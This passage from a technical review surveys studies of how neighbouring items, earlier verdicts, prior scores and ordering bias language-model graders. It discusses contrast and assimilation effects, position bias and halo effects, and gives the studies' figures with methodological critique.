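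Earlier items can also serve as examples of how to answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for finding the first mistake in each of several worked solutions in one context. The model sees each solution after the earlier ones and their proposed labels. In practice this led to a failure, because the model learned from those labels as if they were examples. Batching can therefore carry a mistaken verdict over to later items, as well as a useful standard.

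Some users want the savings from batching without neighbouring items influencing each grade, so they ask the model to ignore those items. The batch prompt in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) contains several questions, each with a student's answer, and an instruction to grade every answer "independently". The other answers remain in the context, and the instruction may not work. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests in which models chose between two options. With one style of label, telling the models to avoid position bias made them over 5 percentage points more likely to favour the second option.

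### Several criteria for one answer

Other studies use prompts with one answer and several criteria. A grader then has good reason to let one verdict inform another, because a factual error can make an answer both less accurate and less useful. This differs from grading different students' essays together, where an error in one essay is no reason to mark down another.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports a drop in accuracy in seven of eight settings. The settings combine two graders, two models that wrote the answers, and two subjects, medicine and science. There were no human labels, so "accuracy" means agreement with the majority of three stronger models.

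The small grader became more lenient. It accepted more of the criteria that an answer met, but also more of the criteria that the answer did not meet. The rise in accepted criteria was largest in the early and middle parts of the list.

When the researchers combined the verdicts into a total score for each answer, two answers to the same question tied more often in seven of the eight settings. With the small grader, ties rose from 26 to 64 percent of pairs in one setting. With the larger grader, they rose by at most 7 percentage points. These scores come from training runs, in which the answers could also differ between the two methods, so the grader may not have caused the whole increase.

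*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares LLM verdicts on the same answer and criterion when the criterion is judged alone and alongside others. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways 89 percent of the time. Each conversation had up to ten criteria, though, and all the verdicts stayed the same in only 36 percent of conversations. Random variation cannot explain this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98 percent of the time when they repeated the same evaluation. On answers to research questions, scored from 0 to 4, the average change in score grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

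Scores changed in both directions. In one example, a grader gave an answer 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factual support when it judged each criterion alone. When it judged both together with readability, the comprehension score rose to 4 and the factual support score fell to 2. General leniency would have raised both scores, and so would a pull toward the average of the three, since readability scored higher than the other two.

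Verdicts that change when criteria are judged together aren't necessarily worse. The same work measures agreement with GPT-4.1 on the medical conversations. Judging the criteria together raised agreement for the two smallest models, from 73 to 77 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 70 to 73 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and lowered it by about one percentage point for the two larger models. This conflicts with the idea that a prompt with many criteria always makes small models grade worse than it makes larger ones.

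The usual reason for separating criteria is the halo effect, in which a general impression affects the judgment of every quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate prompts in its main tests for this reason. The halo effect is a kind of assimilation between criteria. LLM graders show it, though perhaps no more than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in scores for different traits of the same essays. On both sets of essays with a direct comparison, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

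The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, also compared scoring criteria together with scoring them separately. According to Padolsey, one model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity alone, but 4 when it scored other criteria at the same time. Models also tended to give weaker scores for negative traits, such as sexism, when judging them alongside other qualities. A halo effect might explain this if the texts were otherwise good. But the clarity drop comes from a single model and item, and Padolsey describes the effects as variable.

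The best evidence against separating criteria comes from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which compared model judgments with human ones. Twelve models judged 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, choosing the better response or declaring a tie on each of five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. The researchers measured agreement with people by macro-F1, which weights the three possible verdicts equally and has a maximum of 100.

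When the models gave no written reasons, judging each criterion in a separate prompt lowered the average by only 0.2 points. When they had to give reasons, it lowered the average by 3.0 points, and every model did worse. The reasons were about twice as long in separate prompts but matched the human verdicts less often. Judging the criteria together appears to have helped slightly, or at least kept the models from writing too much about each one. One person labelled each pair and another reviewed the labels, so some disagreement may reflect human error, though that would affect both methods.

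## LLM experiments that control the earlier items and verdicts

A few experiments control what a model reads before it grades the target item, whereas comparisons of single-item and batched grading usually don't control the neighbouring items. Some of these experiments change the quality of the earlier items, some change the verdicts on them, and most change both. The distinction matters because, in people, the previous item and its rating seemed to have opposite effects, which partly cancel when an experiment changes both.

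### Good and poor passages at the top of a list

Scholer and colleagues found that human assessors who begin with poor documents tend to score later ones more generously. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* describes a similar test of four language models, now several generations old. The researchers used passages that people had already scored for relevance from 0 to 3. The targets were four or eight passages with a score of 2. Each set of targets appeared in two lists, after passages with a score of 3 in one and after passages with a score of 0 in the other. The model received the whole list in one prompt and then scored every passage.

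The researchers ran 20 trials for each of ten queries. The table shows the targets' average score across the queries after relevant passages and after irrelevant ones.

| Model | 4 opening passages, 4 targets | 4 opening passages, 8 targets | 8 opening passages, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37, 1.86 | 1.42, 1.80 | 1.30, 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08, 1.67 | 1.24, 1.74 | 1.29, 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68, 2.07 | 1.91, 2.08 | 1.97, 2.10 |
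| Llama 2 70B | 1.65, 2.04 | 1.81, 1.83 | 1.75, 1.70 |

The two lists have the same number of passages, so leniency in long prompts cannot explain the gaps. In most cases the targets scored lower after relevant passages, which is a contrast effect. GPT-4's largest gap was 0.77 points, about a quarter of the scale, compared with about 8 percent of the scale when Burns and colleagues compared ratings of faces shown among unattractive and attractive faces.

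The sizes of the gaps also fit the contrast formula, at least for the GPT models. In the formula, the gap is proportional to the difference in average quality between the two lists. That difference is 1.5 points when a list has as many opening passages as targets, and 1 point when four opening passages come before eight targets. The gap in the middle column should therefore be two-thirds of the gap in the other columns. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it is between 70 and 75 percent of the average gap in those columns.

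Range-frequency theory predicts nearly the same pattern, because the opening passages determine how many items the targets outrank. A change of evaluation mode would also produce nearly the same pattern, and the results cannot distinguish this change from contrast without a score for the targets alone.

The Llama models' results were less consistent. The smaller model's gap shrank as the lists grew, and in the longest lists Llama 2 70B scored the targets slightly higher after relevant passages. The researchers suggest that the first scores may have acted as an anchor. But the average difference was only 0.05 points, and its p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence in an experiment with twelve such comparisons. The results also varied by query. Five queries showed significantly higher scores after relevant passages, two showed significantly lower scores, and three showed no clear difference.

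The p-values probably overstate the certainty of all the results. Scores in the same list can influence one another, and one query had only 15 suitable targets, so the same passages appeared in many trials. Agreement across queries is better evidence. At every list length, GPT-4 scored the targets lower after relevant passages for at least nine of the ten queries.

The experiment controls the quality of the opening passages, but the model also wrote scores for them before scoring the targets, so a target that followed eight excellent passages usually also followed a run of high scores. The contrast may come from the passages or from a tendency to even out the scores, similar to how asylum judges and umpires avoided repeating their last decision. As with the human assessors, any pull toward the earlier scores must have been weaker than the contrast, at least for the GPT models.

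An experiment could remove one of these influences by having the model read the opening passages but score only the targets. Moving the strong or weak passages to the end of the list would show whether they have to come first to affect the target scores.

In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) used 49 queries to test a possible remedy for the effect. They told GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models to imitate people with particular personalities, and measured how much the targets' scores still differed between the two kinds of list. Imitating an agreeable person reduced the difference in all eight setups for both Llama models, but in none for GPT-3.5.

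Chen and colleagues report the size of the difference without its sign, so their results don't show whether these models had the same contrast. They also didn't measure accuracy, so a personality that led the model to give every passage a 2 would look like a perfect remedy. Neither study tested a model from 2025 or 2026, so the best-controlled evidence on the quality of neighbours is also the most dated.

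### Histories of "yes" and "no"

A model that has just rejected ten pieces of code may judge the eleventh differently than it would have alone. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this in 84,088 calls to 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models judged whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy.

Each of 63 test items appeared alone and at the end of conversations that already contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 items with verdicts. Temkit constructed these histories in advance so that the verdicts were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes" or evenly split. Most of the models judged every combination ten times.

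Temkit concludes that a history pulls the next verdict toward the answer that dominates it, which would be assimilation. The numbers do not support this. The bias score for an item is

bias = P(r | history) − P(r | alone)

where P is the share of the ten verdicts that match r. The answer r is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history, and "no" after the other two kinds. A negative score after a "no" history therefore means that the model said "no" less often than when it judged the item alone.

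| History | Average bias score | Implied change in "yes" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 percentage points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 percentage points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 percentage points |

By this formula, every kind of history made "yes" more common. The main result, an average bias score of −0.054 (d = −0.17), does not measure a shift in either direction, because it combines changes in "no" verdicts with changes in "yes" verdicts. Temkit describes it as a shift of about five percentage points toward "no".

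If the formula is a misprint and the analysis counted "yes" verdicts throughout, the scores would show what the abstract reports, but other results in the same work count against this explanation. In one follow-up, Temkit measured the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano would begin its answer with "yes". It averaged 0.13 for code judged alone and rose after both "no" histories and "yes" histories. Llama 3.2 3B, which started at 0.14, also became more likely to say "yes" after either kind of history.

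An appendix lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected all ten times when it judged them alone and approved all ten times after a history of "no" verdicts. Each has a bias score of −1.

The arithmetic also implies that the negative scores measure a fall in "no" verdicts. In another follow-up with the same two models and code, "no" histories produced average scores between −0.36 and −0.39. The share of "yes" verdicts can't fall by 0.36 if it starts at about 0.13.

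The study is therefore not evidence of assimilation. "Yes" verdicts became more common after every history, but they were about six percentage points more common after "no" histories than after "yes" histories, which is contrast. A change of evaluation mode would produce this pattern if the models start with a very strict standard, because any history would then lower the standard and a history of poor items would lower it most. The code results fit this explanation, since the two models rejected most code when they judged it without a history, although at least a third of it was meant to be clearly good. However, this is a reinterpretation of averages, and confirming it would require recalculating the public data with all the changes measured in the same direction.

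Even then, the study would not separate the effect of the earlier items from the effect of the earlier verdicts. The verdicts in the histories were correct, so a history of "no" verdicts was also a history of bad code, abusive comments or unhealthy meals.

Some of the results do not depend on the sign. In 15 percent of combinations, the model's most common verdict after a history differed from its most common verdict on the item alone. The figure was about 29 percent for code, 11 percent for comments and 6 percent for meals. Random variation probably explains only a small part of these differences, because models gave the same verdict about 97 percent of the time when they repeatedly judged an item alone. But Temkit could not read 7 percent of the responses as a yes or a no, and the share was higher for items judged alone. Depending on what those responses meant, the headline d could be anywhere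 from −0.03 to −0.32.

Histories had more influence on items about which a model was unsure. The average bias score was −0.135 for the most uncertain items, compared with −0.041 for items that always got the same verdict when the model graded them alone. Hierarchical encoding also predicts a stronger influence under uncertainty, but toward the neighbours, and these scores, like the headline figure, combine shifts in different directions. Almost any influence would produce this pattern, because a verdict changes more easily when the model is already close to changing it.

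Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty and the size of the change, ignoring its sign. Part of that correlation is due to chance, because a model that outputs "yes" half the time might do so four times in one set of ten and six times in the next, even if the history has no effect.

Overall, fifty earlier items had about the same effect as five. This would make sense if the model's standard depended on the average quality of the earlier items, since an average does not grow with the number of items. In the probability test, however, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" rose by a further 0.04 after "no" histories and 0.13 after "yes" histories as the history grew from 5 to 50 items.

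In the follow-up on position, Temkit placed five "no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50 turns, and filled the other 45 with evenly split verdicts. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough in any position. But the same two models had already scored −0.30 and −0.45 on the same code after 50 evenly split turns, an average of about −0.38, so the five "no" turns seem to have had no additional effect.

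Replacing the earlier items with factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, reduced the shift from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the shift therefore required earlier items with verdicts, although a long conversation accounts for some of it, at least in the Llama model.

Finally, Temkit reversed the question to "Should this code be rejected?", so that "yes" became the unfavourable answer. If the word "no" has a special influence, histories full of "no" should have the larger effect under both wordings. If rejection has the special influence, histories full of "yes" should have the larger effect under the reversed wording. The two models gave different patterns, but with 21 items neither difference was significant.

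### An earlier score for the same answer

A grader may also see an earlier score for the answer it is grading, as when a system sends work back for revision and keeps the old score in its records. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 fixed answers, such as summaries and code reviews, in about 185,000 successful calls. The models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

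The researchers gave the model the same answer text in three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. In the second, it also described the answer as a revision. In the third, it kept that description and added an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew this score at random between 0 and 3.99, but the prompt presented it as genuine.

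The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

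The 95 percent interval for the change in score lies below zero for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The average change also varied with the type of work: it was −0.05 for code review and −0.34 for factual questions. Scores fell even for answers that were not near the top of the scale. The average change was −0.23 for answers that a model scored between 3 and 4.5 without the extra information.

These results look like assimilation toward a low score, but they do not isolate the score's effect. The third condition also added an attempt number. Because every prior score was below the acceptance threshold, the prompt also implied that the work had already failed at least once. A model that graded any previously failed submission more harshly would produce the same fall, whatever the prior score.

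Varying the prior score helps separate the two, although Kapetanovic and colleagues did this systematically for only a few answers. When GPT-4.1 graded one summary, each extra point in the prior score raised its own score by 0.27 points. If the model had moved 27 percent of the way toward the prior score, its average would have fallen from 4.25 to 3.77. The observed average was 3.82, so a simple pull toward the prior score accounts for most of the effect on that summary.

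The result was different for a piece of creative writing. GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the first digit was almost always a 4, whether the prior score was 1 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues interpret this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the extra information matters more than the value of the prior score. But 4.2 and 4.5 have the same first digit, so looking only at that digit could miss a smaller effect of the prior score's value.

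With a warning to disregard prior scores, GPT-4.1's score for the summary no longer rose or fell with the prior score, but the average still dropped by 0.46 points, slightly more than the 0.43 without the warning. Something about the added text other than the number itself seems to have still lowered the score. Asking the model to analyse each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points.

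The strongest evidence of assimilation in this work comes from a classification task. GPT-4.1 classified 219 human-labeled marketing messages into three categories, from compliant to prohibited. It matched the human labels 76.3 percent of the time on its own and 68.5 percent of the time when the prompt contained a wrong label as the earlier verdict.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had chosen that label at random from the two wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points, and agreement with the label in the prompt rose by 7.3. If the extra text had merely confused the model, agreement should have risen by only about half as much as accuracy fell. General harshness cannot easily explain the result either, because the wrong label was sometimes the more lenient one.

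The warning worked better here than on the summary. When the model was warned, its accuracy was the same with and without the wrong label, although the interval includes a loss or gain of about five percentage points.

Another classifier had already mislabeled every message in a second set of 222. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of the labels when it did not see the earlier label and 11.3 percent when it did. Telling it only that the message was a resubmission made little difference, with 23.0 percent corrected.

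In Kramer and Pustelnik's experiment, clicking a random number before rating a face barely influenced people's ratings. The random scores here had more effect, but they were presented as scores for the same answer. A teacher who learns that a colleague gave an essay 2 out of 5 has some reason to look for faults in it, but a low score for another student's essay gives no such reason. Grades that move toward an earlier score for the same answer may therefore not move toward the scores of other students' work.

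### Student reports in one conversation

In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. The model graded the reports independently, then in a running conversation in ascending order of file name, and then in descending order. The researchers repeated each condition three times and averaged the grades.

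"Ascending" and "descending" refer to alphabetical order, not the quality of the work. Grades in both sequences differed significantly from the independent grades (p < 0.001), but not from each other (p = 0.151). Zhou and colleagues report these tests without the average grades, so the results show that history changed the grades but not whether it raised or lowered them. Assimilation, contrast and a uniform change in leniency all remain possible.

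The history also changed the students' rankings. Zhou and colleagues measured how similarly two sets of grades ranked the reports, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.37 between the independent grades and the ascending sequence, 0.51 between the independent grades and the descending sequence, and 0.53 between the two sequences.

Grok graded the full set of 180 reports several times independently, and any two attempts agreed at 0.67 or higher. Averages of three attempts should agree more closely than single attempts do, so random variation is unlikely to explain the lower figures.

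The evidence that independent grading is more accurate is much weaker. Of the reports that human graders had given a B or less, independent grading placed 42 percent in its bottom fifth, compared with 33 percent for the ascending sequence and 25 percent for the descending one. Those percentages would correspond to 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12. For the bottom two-fifths, independent grading and the descending sequence tied at 50 percent.

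As in a normal grading session, each earlier report came with the grade and comments Grok had given it. A change could therefore come from the other students' work, from those grades and comments, or from the context growing longer with each report.

### Changing only the verdict

To isolate the effect of an earlier verdict, an experiment must keep the earlier item the same and change only the response to it. Armstrong (2026) did this with 22 open-weight models in *Written Once, Read Differently*. In one conversation, the model is asked whether chess is a sport, "Yes" is inserted as its own answer, and it is then asked whether chess is physically demanding. The other conversation is identical except that the inserted answer is "No". Armstrong compared the models' second answers across 3,600 pairs of questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups.

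In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, an inserted "Yes" made a second "yes" more likely in fewer than half of the pairs. In the three base models, which lack that training, it did so in 63, 74 and 93 percent of pairs. One small Qwen model followed the first answer in 12 percent of pairs when the prompt asked for answers to an opinion survey, and in 81 percent when it asked the model to be a helpful assistant.

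Some of the movement away from the first answer is probably logical. Anyone who says chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Two students' essays have no such connection, so the direction in these tests does not predict the direction in grading. But the same questions produced different patterns in base models and their trained versions, so logic cannot fully explain the movement. A pull toward past verdicts cannot be assumed in every model.

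Armstrong also traced how the inserted word affects later answers. Replacing "No" with "Yes" shifts the model's internal activity in a direction that is largely the same across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17 percent of the effect on the second answer in any model. The models differed mainly in how the shift affected their later answers, which is why one verdict could raise the chance of another "yes" in one case and lower it in another. In a few of the smaller models, removing the direction also changed many answers to questions asked alone, so it is not yet a practical way to correct a grader.

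*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that models carrying out tasks over many steps can imitate their own past responses as if these were examples to follow. A grader might copy its past verdicts in the same way, which would produce assimilation. But those tasks involve choosing actions, and there is often a good reason to repeat an action that worked before, which doesn't apply to repeating a grade.

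Armstrong isolates the effect of a verdict, though not in grading. The label test by Kapetanovic and colleagues nearly does so in a realistic task, but the earlier verdict was on the same message. Neither measures the effect of an earlier item that has no verdict. The experiments with the passages, the "yes" and "no" histories and the student reports all combined earlier items with their verdicts.

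A grading experiment could separate the effect of an earlier essay's quality from the effect of its score by placing a good or a poor essay before the target, and giving each a high score in one condition and a low score in another. Suppose a good essay lowers the target's score by 0.5 points compared with a poor one, and a high score raises it by 0.5 points compared with a low one. In an ordinary history, good essays have high scores and poor ones have low scores, so the two effects would cancel and the target's score would be the same after either essay. The target would score a full point higher after a poor essay with a high score than after a good essay with a low score.

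A mismatched score, such as a 2 beside an excellent essay, may signal to the model that the marking is strict. Leaving the first essay unscored would avoid this problem and match the experiment in which people only looked at a face before rating the next one.

### Grading each item in a fresh context

Single-item grading prevents neighbours from influencing a score, whichever explanation is right. Temkit recommends it, as do Zhou and colleagues. The context also has to be free of old verdicts, because Kapetanovic and colleagues found that these influenced models grading one answer at a time. If a pipeline sends a revised essay to a new conversation but includes its previous grade, that grade could still influence the new one.

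Zhou and colleagues also suggest starting a new session for each batch of submissions. This stops history from building up over a whole course, but a submission's neighbours in the batch still influence its grade. Temkit's finding that five earlier items had about as much effect as fifty suggests that short batches might not help much.

When grading every item separately costs too much, Temkit recommends separately grading just the items the model is unsure about. Users can find these items from the probabilities that some models provide for their answers, or by grading each item several times, though repeated grading uses up much of the saving. For the items left in batches, Temkit recommends mixing expected passes and fails in random order.

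Separate contexts can also help when one essay receives several scores. In the essay audit from *LLM Judges as Raters*, scoring each trait in its own call halved the halo effect. Other tests of scoring criteria separately had mixed results, so separate calls do not guarantee better agreement with people.

A fresh context removes any useful comparison, such as the one that helped in Yuan and colleagues' small batches. Each model then grades essays by its own standard, and those standards differ greatly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, two models that correlated equally well with human scores disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

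Averaging repeated scores does not correct a consistent bias like this. It is more useful to have the model grade 30 to 100 essays that people have already scored, then adjust its scale to match the human scores. In the audit, this removed most of the error that such an adjustment could remove. It also holds every essay to the same external standard without putting other students' work in the prompt.

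## LLM studies that keep the set and change only its order

When a model grades the same ten essays in two different orders, their average quality stays the same, as do each essay's rank and place in the range. These properties therefore can't explain why an essay's score changes between orders. Hierarchical encoding, contrast with the average, a change of evaluation mode and range-frequency theory all predict identical scores in both orders.

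The argument is weaker for a conversation, where the model scores each essay before seeing the rest. The average of the essays so far depends on their order, but less and less as the conversation goes on, because by the ninth of ten essays the model has already seen eight of the other nine. If order affects scores as strongly near the end of a batch as near the start, a running average is an unlikely cause.

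### Two answers in both orders

Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, used the smallest possible sets, pairs of student essays. They asked five models which essay in each pair was better, or whether the two were equal, then asked again with the order reversed. On essays by learners of English, Mistral-7B changed 51.4 percent of its choices, Llama 3.2 3B 39.0 percent, Llama 3.1 8B 23.8 percent, GPT-4o 17.0 percent and GPT-4o-mini 10.5 percent. The models ran with little randomness, so position bias probably caused most of these changes.

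Newer models tend to have less position bias, but not all do. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. Seventeen models favoured one position by less than 6 percentage points, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 points. GPT-5.4 favoured one position by 8 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when given the same prompt repeatedly, so repeating the prompt without reversing the answers would have made it look reliable.

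No More Marking, an organisation that runs writing assessments for schools, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make 398 choices between stories by ten-year-olds. Reversing the order of the stories changed 23 percent of the choices, and the model tended to prefer the second story. People seem to have very little position bias in this task. In the organisation's records of more than 37 million human decisions, judges chose the script on the left 51 percent of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 23 percent, because a judge whose choices often changed when the scripts were swapped would still choose the left script about half the time if those changes favoured left and right equally.

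The same model can favour different positions on different tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it mostly preferred the second of two summaries. In 83 percent of the cases where its verdict depended on the order, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders.

A common remedy is to ask in both orders and count contradictory answers as a tie. For Mistral-7B, this raised agreement with human scores on the learners' essays from 0.51 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the two GPT-4o models, whose answers contradicted each other less often, agreement fell by less than 0.01.

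### Longer lists in different orders

Order can matter far more in a long list. Korikov and colleagues also asked models to rank passages instead of scoring them. When GPT-4o received 30 legal passages in the search system's order, its ranking quality was 46 out of 100. Shuffling the same passages lowered the quality to 14, below the 37 of the search system's own ranking. The models often returned the same sequence of positions for different shuffles, such as third, twelfth, then thirteenth, regardless of which passages were in those positions.

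Scores were much less sensitive to order than rankings were, but they also showed position effects. When Korikov and colleagues cut an unshuffled list into smaller batches, average scores could jump at the start of each new batch. The passages at the start of a batch ranked just below the end of the previous batch in the search results, so their relevance is unlikely to explain the jump.

Reversing the order of items in a conversation also changes which items come before a given target, so position alone may not explain why Grok ranked the student reports differently when Zhou and colleagues reversed their order.

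Temkit had three models grade 21 items in a sorted order and a mixed one, with each model building up a history of its own verdicts. In the sorted order, which ran from good items to bad, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7 percent to 100 percent. A grader with no memory would show a similar rise because the items were getting worse, though Temkit attributes it to the growing history. The average shift from the verdicts on items judged alone was larger in the mixed order (d = −0.46) than in the sorted one (d = −0.07), so mixing good and bad items does not make batch grading equivalent to grading each item alone. The average may have been smaller in the sorted order because opposite shifts cancelled.

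### Thirty proposals in 200 orders

Li and Ding collected enough data to estimate several effects of order at once. Their three graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each judged the 30 research proposals in the same 200 shuffled orders, giving 6,000 verdicts per grader.

Gemini accepted 73.0 percent of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6 percent right after an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95 percent interval 3.9 to 8.9). The other two models showed a similar pattern.

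Part of that gap would exist even if the verdicts had no influence on one another. Suppose a model always accepts the same 20 proposals and always rejects the other 10. The proposal after an acceptance is equally likely to be any of the other 29, and the model accepts 19 of those (65.5 percent). After a rejection, it accepts 20 of the other 29 (69.0 percent). The difference of 3.4 points is the largest that a fixed set of 30 can produce in this way. It lies just outside Li and Ding's interval, so the set alone cannot explain their result.

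Differences in leniency between batches work in the opposite direction. If a model is generous throughout one batch and strict throughout another, acceptances will tend to follow acceptances. The raw gap mixes all these influences, so Li and Ding fitted a formula that estimates them together:

log-odds of acceptance = θ + β<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>Y<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>Y<sub>3</sub> + γF + u

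The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so they are 0 when the two are equally likely and positive when acceptance is more likely. θ is the quality of the proposal as this grader judges it. Y<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the grader accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, and Y<sub>2</sub> and Y<sub>3</sub> are defined the same way for the proposals two and three places back. F is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 for the rest. The last term, u, is a random shift that all the proposals in a batch share.

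Li and Ding used the data to choose how many earlier verdicts to include. They included one for Gemini and three for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude. β<sub>1</sub> was negative for all three graders, so an acceptance made another acceptance less likely.

Being first had opposite effects with two of the graders, lowering a proposal's chance of acceptance with Gemini (estimated γ = −0.528) and raising it with Claude (γ = +1.879). In simulated batches of six equally good proposals, the formula for Claude implies acceptance rates of 91 percent for the first proposal and 42 percent for the second. The formula for Gemini implies 66 and 70 percent.

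To check the formula, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches and compared them with simulations based on the earlier estimates. They measured how often each pair of verdicts, such as a rejection and then an acceptance, occurred one, two or three places apart. Of 36 such frequencies, 34 fell within the 95 percent prediction intervals, which were at most 5.5 percentage points wide. The formula therefore predicts the sequence of verdicts well, but this doesn't show that the graders compute anything like it, and Li and Ding describe it only as a working approximation.

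### Recent verdicts compared with an average

For Claude, the estimates of β<sub>1</sub>, β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> were −1.055, −0.380 and −0.311. A proposal with an even chance of acceptance after three rejections has log-odds of 0. If Claude had instead accepted only the most recent of those three earlier proposals, the log-odds would be −1.055, a chance of about 26 percent. If it had accepted all three, they would be −1.746, or about 15 percent.

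A grader that compared each proposal with the plain average of the last three verdicts would weight all three equally. The table shows Claude's estimated weights next to equal weights with the same total.

| Which of the last three proposals the grader accepted | Chance of acceptance, Claude's weights | Chance of acceptance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Only the most recent | 26% | 36% |
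| Only the one two places back | 41% | 36% |
| Only the one three places back | 42% | 36% |
| The two most recent | 19% | 24% |
| All three | 15% | 15% |

The most recent verdict has about 60 percent of the total weight. If all earlier verdicts counted equally, its share would be only about 3 percent by the end of a batch of 30, so its influence should fade as the batch goes on. For Gemini, however, the difference between proposals that followed a rejection and those that followed an acceptance persisted across positions. This also counts against a quota, because a grader that aimed to accept about 20 proposals would have to count every earlier acceptance, not mainly the last.

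These results do not rule out comparison with an average that favours recent items. For example, a grader might keep a standard and adjust it a little after each proposal. In the simplest version, each item's weight would be a constant fraction of the next item's weight. Claude's weights do not fit this closely. Going back in time, the second is 36 percent of the first and the third is 82 percent of the second, though the estimates are uncertain. GPT-5.4-mini's results fit less well, because the verdicts one and three places back had clear effects but the verdict two places back did not.

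### The shift that a whole batch shares

The shared shift u raises or lowers the chance of acceptance for every proposal in a batch, so it might look like an effect of the group. For GPT-5.4-mini, the variance of u was 1.173. A proposal with an even chance in a typical batch would therefore have a chance of about 25 percent in a batch one standard deviation stricter and about 75 percent in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. For Gemini and Claude, with variances of 0.446 and 0.418, the corresponding chances would be about 34 and 66 percent.

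Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so their average quality cannot have caused the change in leniency. The shift could come from randomness in how a model generates text, or from an order effect that the other terms don't capture, such as a strong first few proposals that affect how the model grades the rest.

The design also can't rule out that the average has an influence. If the other 29 proposals made each one look worse by a constant amount, they would do so in all 200 batches, and the formula would include this effect in θ, the proposal's quality. Detecting it would require replacing some proposals with stronger or weaker ones, or grading each proposal alone. Li and Ding's data are therefore evidence that recent items or verdicts influence the grading, but they don't settle whether the whole set does too.

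### The previous verdict or the previous proposal

The formula includes the previous verdict but not the quality of the previous proposal. Because good proposals are usually accepted, the verdict may partly reflect that quality. If a proposal looks weaker after an excellent one, this contrast would produce a negative β<sub>1</sub> even if the word "accept" had no effect. Studies of people who rate faces one after another have the same problem.

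Li and Ding's data might help to separate the two explanations. Many proposals were probably accepted in some of the 200 batches and rejected in others, so an analysis could compare how the next proposal did after each verdict on the same proposal. If it did equally well in both cases, the verdict would not matter. Adding the previous proposal's estimated quality to the formula would make this comparison for all the proposals at once. The check on 100 new batches does not settle the question, because both explanations predict similar sequences of verdicts.

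Slow changes in leniency within a batch are less of a problem here than in the studies of faces. They could hide some of the contrast but could not create it, as with the asylum judges and umpires, whose decisions also tend to alternate.

Armstrong's experiment with inserted answers is some evidence that a verdict can cause contrast independently of the item. But the questions in that experiment were often logically related, whereas two research proposals usually are not.

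### How this fits with the conversation histories

Li and Ding found contrast, as did the experiment that placed relevant or irrelevant passages at the top of a list. Temkit concluded instead that a history of verdicts pulls the next one toward the majority, but if the scores in that study mean what their formula implies, they also show contrast.

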